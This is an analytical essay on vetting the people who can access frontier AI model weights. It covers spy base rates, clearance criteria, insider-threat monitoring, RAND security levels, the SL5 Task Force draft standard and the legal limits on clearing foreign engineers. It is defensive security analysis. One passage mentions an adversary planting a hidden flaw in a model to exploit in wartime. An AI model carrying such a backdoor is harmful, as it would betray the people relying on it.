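Investigators have good reason to ask about debt. About a third of the spies in Herbig's 2017 study (68 of 209) had trouble with debt shortly before they began spying. Suppose that a tenth of loyal employees have similar trouble. An employee in debt would then be more than three times as likely to be a spy as the average employee. But in the National Research Council's imaginary workforce of 10,000, about three of the ten spies and 999 of the loyal employees would be in debt. An agency that refused everyone in debt would turn away about 1,000 people and still employ about seven spies.

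Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reported that 39 percent of 148 American spies had foreign relatives, well above the share among cleared people in general. But in most of those cases, the relative played no part in the spy's recruitment and came from or lived in a friendly country.

Personality doesn't reliably predict who will leak either. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* says that a mix of narcissistic and antisocial traits is the most common personality type in studies of spies, but that these traits rarely lead to malicious acts.

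Jaros and colleagues tested the adjudicators' criteria by comparing the behaviour of their 83 offenders before arrest with the 13 guidelines. All 83 matched at least one guideline, but the most common matches mostly described the crime itself. For example, 81 people had broken the rules for protecting information, but by then it was usually too late to stop them. Only 21 matched the guideline on finances, and 12 each matched those on alcohol and drugs. Money was the most common motive, driving 40 people, but the researchers thought it came from greed more than debt, and greed may not show up as unpaid bills.

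In 2008 Herbig argued that the guidelines help filter out people who are likely to cause security problems, but that they can't predict who will become a spy. Millions of cleared people have shown some of the same behaviour as spies and never spied.

### How often cleared people spy

In Herbig's figures, 138 people who held clearances began spying over 69 years, an average of two a year. In recent years about four million Americans have held clearances. If that number had applied throughout, roughly one cleared person in two million would have become a known spy each year, or about one in 100,000 over a 20-year career.

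Fifty cleared people began spying in the 1980s, a rate of one in 800,000 clearance holders a year. Between 1990 and 2015, 37 did, a rate of one in 2.8 million a year. The number of clearance holders has changed over time, so these rates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

The true rate must be higher, because the estimate counts only spies who became publicly known. Some were never caught, and the government dealt with others quietly to keep secrets out of court. If only one spy in ten becomes known, the real rate is about one in 200,000 a year, or one in 10,000 over a 20-year career. Even that is a tenth of the rate the National Research Council assumed. At one in 10,000, the more sensitive polygraph setting would flag about 2,000 loyal people for every spy it caught.

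The estimate is much less reliable for leaks to the press. Herbig included a leaker only if the government treated the leak as a crime akin to espionage, which it seldom did before 2009. Only seven of the disclosures or attempts Herbig counted since 1990 went to other Americans, usually journalists. Yet agencies sent the Justice Department reports of 120 suspected leaks in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. That is roughly one report a year for every 40,000 clearance holders, about 50 times the rate for known spies. One person can be behind several leaks, but many leaks are never reported.

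The count also depends on what qualifies as spying. The Cato Institute identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, while Herbig's study counted 67 who began spying between 1990 and 2015. Cato included foreigners and people who stole from private organisations, and many of its spies would never have needed a clearance. Stealing a company's secrets resembles stealing model weights more than most of Herbig's cases do, so an AI company should not assume its own risk is one in two million per person.

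### The case for vetting

Vetting may have kept the rate of known spying low. Lists of spies who held clearances leave out the people vetting rejected, so they are weaker evidence that the guidelines predict poorly. If adjudicators reject most heavy drug users, few spies with clearances will be heavy drug users, however dangerous the rejected applicants might have been.

Herbig's 2008 figures fit that explanation. Among spies who began in the 1980s, 41 percent had used illegal drugs or misused other drugs, compared with only one of the 37 who began between 1990 and 2007. Herbig suggested that the spread of drug testing might be the reason. The later spies were also older and more often civilians, which could explain some of the change.

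Vetting also discourages some people from applying, or from misbehaving once they have a job. The National Research Council thought, based on reports from agencies and indirect scientific evidence, that even the polygraph probably had some value of this kind, because people who believe in the test may confess or stay away. A weak test can therefore still deter people who think it works.

Vetting helps prosecutors too. Cleared people sign agreements not to disclose secrets, which makes it hard for them to plead ignorance later. Lying deliberately on the questionnaire is itself a crime, and may be easier to prove than spying. The vetting file also gives investigators a list of relatives, addresses and past employers. An AI company could get some of the same benefits from a signed agreement and a careful record of who had access.

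The protection from vetting depends on how dangerous the rejected applicants are. Suppose an agency refuses 5 percent of applicants, which is within the range intelligence agencies reported in 2015. If those applicants are 100 times as likely to spy as the rest, refusing them cuts the average risk by 83 percent. If they are only twice as likely, refusing them cuts it by less than 5 percent. Both cases are consistent with the refusal rate, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

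Vetted people can't be compared with similar people who got the same access without vetting, because no such control group exists. Comparing levels of clearance doesn't help much, because people with Top Secret access have more valuable information to sell than people with Secret access, and foreign governments have more reason to approach them. Top Secret holders make up 95 of Herbig's 138 cleared spies, even though there are fewer of them than Secret holders and they go through a deeper investigation.

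Even an experiment might not settle the question. If the government vetted a million people, gave another million the same access without any checks, and followed both groups for ten years, the vetted group would produce about five known spies at the historical rate. If the unvetted group produced ten, the difference could easily be due to chance. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them. Better evidence is hard to get partly because spies are so rare.

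### Watching behaviour instead

Researchers have also looked for warning signs in what people do at work. Jaros and colleagues tried behavioural threat assessment, which specialists developed to prevent violence in schools and workplaces. Its warning signs include alarming remarks, planning, personal setbacks and worried colleagues. Of the 83 offenders, 65 showed at least one of the ten signs in the study. Twenty-one had told somebody outside the scheme what they were doing.

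These signs seem more useful than the clearance guidelines because some appear while there is still time to act. But the researchers did not check how many innocent employees showed the same signs. A demotion or a divorce would count as a sign if it helped push someone to steal, and a manager can't know in advance which ones will.

The method also depends on people reporting what they notice. In 32 of the 83 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. An experiment described in MITRE's *Economic Espionage* suggests that reporting is usually less common. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that at most 39 percent of employees reported signs of an insider threat.

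Computers can monitor people more steadily. MITRE (2024) recorded how people used their computers for a week before, during and after a set task, collecting more than ten terabytes of data on emails, file use, printing, web browsing and other activity. The researchers compared harmless users with malicious ones and compiled many warning signs in how people searched for and gathered information.

In 2020 Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood trained such a system on simulated records of office workers' computer use. At its best, it caught 85 percent of the malicious insiders and wrongly flagged 0.78 percent of the other users. In the National Research Council's hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies, that would mean eight or nine spies caught and 78 false alarms. About one flagged person in ten would be a spy, compared with one in 201 at the more sensitive polygraph setting.

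False alarms are easier to handle in a small workforce. Among 300 employees with access to weights, a system that accurate would wrongly flag two or three people, and a security team could investigate each case thoroughly. But people would trigger new false alarms as they changed projects, and behaviour in real offices is less orderly than in a simulation. The researchers also had labelled examples of theft to learn from, and most companies have few or none.

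These programs mostly detect thefts that have already begun. Le and colleagues' fastest detection came 14 minutes after the first malicious act. That may be soon enough to stop someone who is collecting documents over several months, but not someone who needs only a few minutes to copy a file. The programs also need a baseline of normal work for comparison. Engineers who train AI models routinely move very large files, so a theft might not stand out, just as Snowden's copying did not.

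## How are people with access to AI weights vetted now, and what is proposed?

AI companies say they vet the people who handle their weights, but they publish little about how. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone interviews an engineer's former colleagues, how often a company repeats its checks or how many applicants it turns away. Outside researchers face lighter checks, which are easier to describe because the application forms are public. The most detailed plans for stricter vetting come from RAND and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that published a draft security standard in March 2026.

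### What AI companies disclose

In November 2026 Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it ran strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the newspaper's account, which relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its staff. "Strict" vetting could mean anything from a criminal record search to interviews like those in a Tier 5 investigation.

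Anthropic was more specific about the threat in a stock-market filing made before it listed its shares that month. It told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. A background check is well suited to this problem, because an employer who checks identity documents and calls past employers has a good chance of catching an applicant who invented a degree or borrowed a stranger's name. Anthropic also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure people who already worked there, and a check at hiring offers little protection against that.

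In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of OpenAI's offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

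Former FBI and CIA officers know how to investigate people, but they lose their government powers when they leave. A retired agent working for OpenAI can't search terrorism files or border records. Meta restricts entry to a building, a rough form of need-to-know that reduces the number of people who could steal something but provides no information about the people allowed inside.

Leading companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. In 2025 these contained few firm promises about staff. Nevo pointed out in the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made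 biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Anthropic went further than either company, but in May 2025, as it introduced stronger security for its newest model, it amended its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the new standard did not have to stop "sophisticated insiders". That group included the people with the most access, employees who already had lasting access to systems that process the weights. Companies revise these frameworks often and may have closed some of the gaps since.

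The clearest written commitment to screening comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The code does not specify how thorough the checks must be, and a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same aim. A company could therefore comply with much less vetting than a security clearance requires.

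### What outside researchers must show

Developers that share restricted weights mostly ask where a researcher works. When Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, it considered requests case by case from people at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Copies were circulating on public file-sharing networks about a week later. It is hard to tell from a person's employer whether they will keep a file private, but Google DeepMind still relies mainly on the applicant's organisation in its request form for AlphaFold 3.

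OpenAI asks for more from some people who will never receive its weights. In 2025 it began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security researchers use its models for sensitive work that the models might otherwise refuse. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need even fewer restrictions can apply to an invitation-only programme.

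A researcher may therefore have to prove more to OpenAI for supervised use of a model than to Google DeepMind for a full copy of AlphaFold 3. The models pose different dangers, but OpenAI can monitor a researcher's requests and cut off access, while Google DeepMind cannot take back a copy. If developers checked people more strictly when giving up more control, people who receive weights would face stricter checks than those who use a model under supervision.

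OpenAI's identity checks make a false name harder to use, but like the AlphaFold 3 form they reveal nothing about a person's character.

### RAND's Security Levels

RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights set out five Security Levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, but only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. The table lists each level's main requirements for personnel.

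| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Regular training, practice phishing attacks and monitoring software on work devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme and a way to report security risks |
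| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | A more advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests of employees, and vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material, supervised access for everyone, and protection for key staff |

A company that fully meets SL2 can still be exposed to its own employees, whom RAND described as one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. Protection from insiders begins at SL3 and depends heavily on restricting access. The company reduces the number of people who can use the weights, and even authorised researchers work through software that makes copying difficult instead of opening the file directly.

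Those rules would prohibit the way developers now share restricted weights with outsiders. From SL2 upwards, a company must keep its weights on controlled servers and never on laptops, so a researcher who downloads a copy to an ordinary computer breaks the rule even after passing a background check. Vetting the recipients therefore doesn't give a model SL2 protection. However, RAND wrote the levels for the most capable models, and a developer may reasonably decide that a specialised scientific model needs less protection.

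RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

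Companies have improved their security in the two years since that study. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others much further behind. Companies do not publish their levels, so this was a personal judgement by Thiergart, who works with them as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force.

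RAND's researchers have also returned to the subject. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the five levels to the techniques that make AI models better, such as a more efficient way to train them. An engineer can carry such a technique out of the building in memory, so the new levels ask more of people:

- Level 2 adds security training, exit procedures for people who leave, and protection for whistleblowers.
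- Level 3 adds screening of new employees, spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour.
- Level 4 adds insider-risk surveillance, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships and compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice something wrong.
- Level 5 adds cleared personnel, a ban on working in more than one compartment and possibly living quarters on site.

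The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, meaning spies and careless talk, as the top threat. Yet the researchers called using cleared staff a "still imperfect" defence against someone planted by a foreign state. They relied more on compartments, which limit what a spy who has passed every check can reach.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of a Californian non-profit. Its participants include decision-makors from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate the protection within six months of deciding they need it.

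*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written as a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, special hardware and a vetting programme. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being thanked does not imply agreement with the whole draft.

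Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. It reviews these ratings every year. Every employee completes a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The company then checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use.

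| Level | Background check | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Stricter terms, including reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, plus interviews with the employee and referees | The two-person rule for certain actions and notice of travel |
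| SenL-5 | Private SF-86, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Special rules for custodians of weights and restrictions after leaving the company |

The interviews bring the top two levels closest to a Tier 5 investigation. How well they work will depend largely on whether interviewers also talk to people the employee didn't suggest, which Snowden's investigators failed to do in 2011.

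Monitoring also increases with the level. At SenL-1 and SenL-2 it consists of periodic criminal record checks and reviews of computer accounts. At SenL-5 the company closely watches what custodians do on the most restricted systems. If warning signs appear, it can suspend a person's access while security, legal and personnel staff investigate the signs together, a kind of cooperation that Teixeira's unit lacked.

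The company repeats its screening every 18 months for ordinary employees (SenL-1) and every 13 months for custodians (SenL-5). The two levels differ much more in the depth of the checks than in their frequency. Both intervals are far shorter than the five years between the government's questionnaire updates, but the government also relies on continuous vetting between updates.

SenL-5 holders are also the only people who may go unescorted into rooms where protected systems can be accessed. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. An outside researcher could presumably work there under supervision but could not remove the weights.

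Thiergart and colleagues called the scheme the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doubted it would be strong enough. They described private vetting as "inherently limited", and the first open question listed in the draft is whether it would be adequate. They suggested companies might need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

The SL5 Task Force has since turned those suggestions into two separate routes in its standard, last updated on 4 June (SL5 Task Force, 2026). Under the revised rule in *Personnel Screening*, a company could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff and decides whom to approve. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree, and Congress might have to pass a law. The other route is the private Sensitivity Levels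 scheme, which a company could start on its own, though it would work much better if the government shared what it knew about applicants.

The revised rule describes vetting for the highest levels as an active area of research. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists as unresolved whether private checks can be sufficient. The task force has also not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under state laws in California and Illinois.

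Another weakness of the private route is that the company judges its own staff. A government adjudicator loses nothing when an engineer fails vetting, but a company may lose a key person weeks before it releases a model. The task force has raised a similar doubt about buildings, because its standard lets a company's own security chief certify them. Having an outside body adjudicate cases or audit a sample of them would reduce the temptation to pass people because they are useful.

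The Private SF-86 would also create the kind of file that intruders stole from the US government in 2015. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* explains that the CIA kept its records elsewhere, so the thieves could identify American diplomats missing from the files as probable CIA officers. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of SenL-5 custodians would know which few dozen people to approach.

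### The argument for government clearances

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for clearances. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that advanced AI would become the most important target of every intelligence service, and that China could spend billions of dollars and use thousands of people to steal it. He wrote that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets at the time, with almost no background checks.

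Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could defend against an attack on that scale, because only a government can subject employees to intense vetting and threaten them with prison if they leak. Governments also have long experience of catching spies. His plan included clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities and less freedom to leave the job. An unnamed security expert he cited thought that China could probably still steal the weights despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought that reducing the probability of theft below 10% would require something close to a government project.

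Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that tighter security would slow research. He argued that a company accepting a 10 percent slowdown alone may lose to its rivals, so none wants to go first. If every American company accepted it, research would run at 90 percent of its speed, but the country would keep its lead instead of losing everything to theft. He added that companies would suffer less if they tightened security gradually than if the government imposed it suddenly in a crisis.

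The point about competition is persuasive, and it explains why companies might welcome a rule that bound them all. The comparison between 90 percent and nothing is weaker, because it holds only if spies would take everything without the new measures and nothing with them. Cleared insiders have leaked secrets for decades. The benefit depends on how many thefts vetting would prevent, which Aschenbrenner did not estimate. He also praised trading firms that keep very valuable secrets without government clearances, though he thought such methods would work only against ordinary industrial spying.

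Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a less drastic plan in 2025. The White House would coordinate a "national AI security sprint" of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, and officials could decide later whether to use them. Nevo agreed with Aschenbrenner that competition discourages companies from spending enough. Companies also bear only part of the harm from a theft. If an enemy planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

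Nevo wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff that would protect secrets without slowing hiring too much. Companies might need exemptions from employment law to use it. As a precedent, Nevo cited Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules that require private operators of nuclear power plants to check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of people who enter sensitive areas alone, and to have them assessed psychologically. A similar law for AI would let companies investigate staff more thoroughly without requiring every engineer to hold a clearance.

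Nevo proposed faster clearances only for key people in the industry, mainly so that officials could share classified warnings with them. Such a clearance lets a company's security chief learn that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a particular team, but it does not vet the team's members. For example, a company with ten cleared managers may know more about threats but still know little about the 300 people who use its weights.

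### The argument for graded checks

Thiergart shares the goal of SL5 but told the 2025 conference that American clearances were too slow for AI companies. The eight-month wait for contractors' employees supports her view, since a leading company may release several models in that time. A preliminary decision comes much sooner, but it would give people access to the weights before their investigations were finished.

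She also thought that companies could not replace the many foreign citizens in their technical teams. China has a larger pool of talent, she argued, so the United States should accept anyone who wants to help and can pass a new kind of check. A graded scheme makes this possible because citizenship need not decide the result. It also reserves the most intrusive questions for the few people who could do the most damage. The Sensitivity Levels only partly follow that principle, because even SenL-1 employees must complete the long disclosure form.

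Other critics worry more about the working conditions of secret work than about the investigation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes secure facilities where armed guards control the doors, staff leave behind their phones and fitness trackers, and few people may enter more than one area. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several teams, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought strict compartments would be particularly hard on them. They also thought the two highest levels would probably change how companies operate. Some of the best researchers might leave for employers with fewer rules, which would also harm security if those employers were careless.

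*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to the reasoning behind the whole plan, arguing that people who describe AI as a struggle between nations help create the dangerous race they fear. Even if that is right, a company would need some vetting without such a race, because criminals and disgruntled employees would still want to steal weights. The objection is strongest against measures that make sense only if a hostile state is about to attack.

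Stricter control of staff could also silence people who have something important to report. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the technology's risks. The restrictions that RAND's researchers list at level 4, such as company review of what employees publish and post online, would give managers more ways to suppress such concerns.

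Aschenbrenner's own dismissal shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. He has said that the document was a harmless set of safety ideas that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He has also said that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Under a vetting scheme, he could also have lost his access rating over the same dispute, and perhaps his chance of similar work elsewhere if companies shared their decisions.

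An applicant who is refused a government clearance can appeal to a panel, which offers some protection that a private scheme might lack. A company that adopted the Sensitivity Levels would have to create its own appeal panel, and employees would have little reason to trust it if the managers they had criticised decided the appeals.

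## Which AI researchers could be cleared, and by what legal route?

An AI company can hire private investigators, but it cannot order a Top Secret investigation of its engineers. The government clears people so that they can use government secrets, and a commercial model's weights are not government secrets. Many of the engineers would also be ineligible because they are not American citizens. In 2026 the Trump administration offered AI companies help with vetting, cut off one company's foreign staff from its newest models for 18 days, and reportedly considered requiring clearances for AI research on codes. None of these steps is publicly known to have created a way to clear the people who handle weights.

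### Why a company cannot order clearances

A contractor's clearances start with a contract. If the Army wants a company to analyse secret satellite images, it first sponsors the company for a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company itself may have classified information. The company can't apply on its own, but a contractor that already has a facility clearance may sponsor a subcontractor. DCSA then checks that the company is organised under American law, has a record of lawful business dealings and is not under enough foreign ownership or influence to put secrets at risk. The senior manager, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme must each get a personal clearance. The company can then request clearances for the analysts who will work on the images.

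Leading AI companies could probably meet these conditions. OpenAI has taken money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Anthropic from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, but DCSA can accept minority foreign stakes and require extra safeguards where it wants them. A company with a classified contract can get clearances for the employees who install its model on a secret network. Employees who train the commercial version don't need classified information, so no agency has grounds to sponsor them. Contractor rules also forbid companies from requesting clearances just to build a reserve of cleared staff.

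The weights are the main obstacle to clearing researchers. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A model that a company trained with its own money for its own customers doesn't qualify. The government could classify the weights if it paid for the training or took control of the model, but the company could then run them only on approved systems and could no longer serve the public from ordinary data centres.

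Congress could create another legal basis, as it has for other dangerous information and materials in private hands. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when a private person works it out without government help, and the Department of Energy can clear employees of private companies to use some of it. The rules for dangerous pathogens are much lighter. Before a scientist may handle anthrax or Ebola virus, even in a private laboratory, the FBI checks the scientist's name and fingerprints against criminal, immigration and other databases, a far shallower check than a Tier 5 investigation. The microbes are not classified and the scientist need not be a citizen, although the law excludes nationals of countries on the US list of terrorism sponsors unless they are permanent residents. Under both these rules and the nuclear plant rules that Nevo cited, the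 government requires vetting without granting anyone a clearance.

In late 2025 ClearanceJobs described a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook", which would cover protecting model weights, insider threats and clearance adjudications. A playbook could set out good vetting practices for companies, but it would not make their weights classified or give their engineers a clearance sponsor.

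### The citizenship rule

Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for American citizens. Naturalised citizens qualify, although adjudicators will still ask about their relatives and property abroad. For everyone else there is a narrow exception, the Limited Access Authorization. An agency can grant one when it has a compelling reason to share particular secrets with a foreign citizen who has special expertise. The conditions are strict:

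- The authorisation covers only a specific project or contract.
- The person may see nothing that the United States would refuse to release to the person's own country.
- Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life.
- A contractor's employee can go no higher than Secret, and cannot see intelligence or the systems that protect government communications.

A Canadian engineer with a rare skill might qualify under the exception for non-citizens, but a Chinese engineer almost certainly would not. The United States releases very little classified information to China, and American investigators can't interview former neighbours there as they would in the United States. The exception also doesn't extend to Top Secret, the standard behind RAND's SL5.

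Export law divides people differently. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so the company may need a licence. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons for this purpose.

| Person | Ordinary security clearance | Access to export-controlled technology in the US |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Eligible | No licence needed |
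| Permanent resident (green card holder) | Ineligible | No licence needed |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | Ineligible | No licence needed |
| Foreign citizen on a work visa | Ineligible | Licence may be needed, depending on the country and the technology |

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) described him as a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card. He could not have obtained an ordinary clearance, but export law would have treated him like an American.

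### How much of the field is foreign

The most widely quoted estimate, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023 (Khawam and Schnabel, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security).

The 70 percent figure includes immigrants who have since become citizens, and it could even count an American with an Oxford degree as foreign-educated, so it doesn't measure how many researchers would be ineligible for a clearance. It also covers leading researchers across the country, many of them at universities, rather than the engineers at a few companies who have access to the weights. AI companies don't publish the citizenship of their staff, so outsiders don't know how many would be excluded.

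China is the largest foreign source of AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers by where they earned their first degree. Khawam and Schnabel cite its tracker for the finding that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo's earlier analysis of NeurIPS 2022 included a more relevant group, top researchers working at American institutions, and found that 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of those researchers have surely become US citizens.

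Even a much smaller share of non-citizens would be a problem. If 300 people at a company had access to its weights and a third were not citizens, a clearance rule would remove 100 people at once, before anyone investigated their conduct. Shortening the access list reduces risk, but this rule would select people by citizenship, and the company might lose the only engineers who understood part of the system.

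### Help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, running joint security tests and improving the protection of data centres.

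Those four words could mean several things. An agency might search its own files for an engineer's name and tell the company whether to worry, which would give a private employer some of the benefit of records it can't search itself. Or it might only send advice on what to ask in interviews. The memorandum does not mention clearances for company staff or give any details of the vetting, and it makes all its instructions subject to existing law and available funds. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the partnerships are voluntary.

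The 120 days ended on 3 October. In August the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in a separate, voluntary programme for testing AI models but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September the NSA and two other agencies published a warning about Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models, a threat the memorandum had singled out. In October the NSA contributed to guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI.

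On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement did not mention vetting, and no agency had publicly announced a vetting service that an AI company could use. Agencies may be checking names for companies in private, and they would have good reason not to disclose it.

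### The June export order

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

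Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government did not publish the original order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time, so outsiders could not see how it treated green card holders. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

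The order involved no vetting. A foreign engineer lost access even after ten years of good service, while an American with gambling debts kept it. The order's one advantage over an investigation as a security measure was that it took effect within hours.

The government may try to impose restrictions like those in the order again. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, and that industry objections kept this out of an executive order that month. The June settlement applied to only two models, so Commerce could impose similar controls on later models.

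### The NSA's plan for cryptography

The first reported proposal to require clearances in the AI industry concerns research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In 2026 AI systems became good enough at cryptography to alarm the NSA. On 6 December Reuters reported that the agency was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold a US clearance to do sensitive cryptographic work. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) and attributed it to two unnamed people, who said the NSA also wanted to see significant code-breaking results first and to limit what commercial users could do.

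Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, the sources said. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who sees such work. The NSA denied slowing down technology, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), but its statement did not directly address the clearance idea.

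Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended a binding rule, who would enforce it or how widely it would apply. Clearances are common in private companies that do sensitive work for the government but have rarely restricted theoretical science. The legal basis is also uncertain, because a company that uses its own model and money to find a weakness has produced something the government does not obviously own or control. In the 1990s, officials tried to restrict encryption through export rules, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged as a limit on free speech. He won before a federal appeals panel in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

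According to one of the two sources, the government could classify foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to see it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for these people or restrict the research to American staff. Estimates mentioned in one of the sources put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a company that waited eight months for its researchers' clearances could fall behind before they started work. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would continue the research in the meantime.

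The proposal could also affect access to weights. If a model can find weaknesses in codes, anyone with its weights can use it to find them, so a rule that controlled only the findings would leave an obvious gap. The NSA has not publicly proposed clearances for everyone with access to such a model, which would be a far larger step than clearing a few teams of cryptographers.

### Vetting by contacts and conduct

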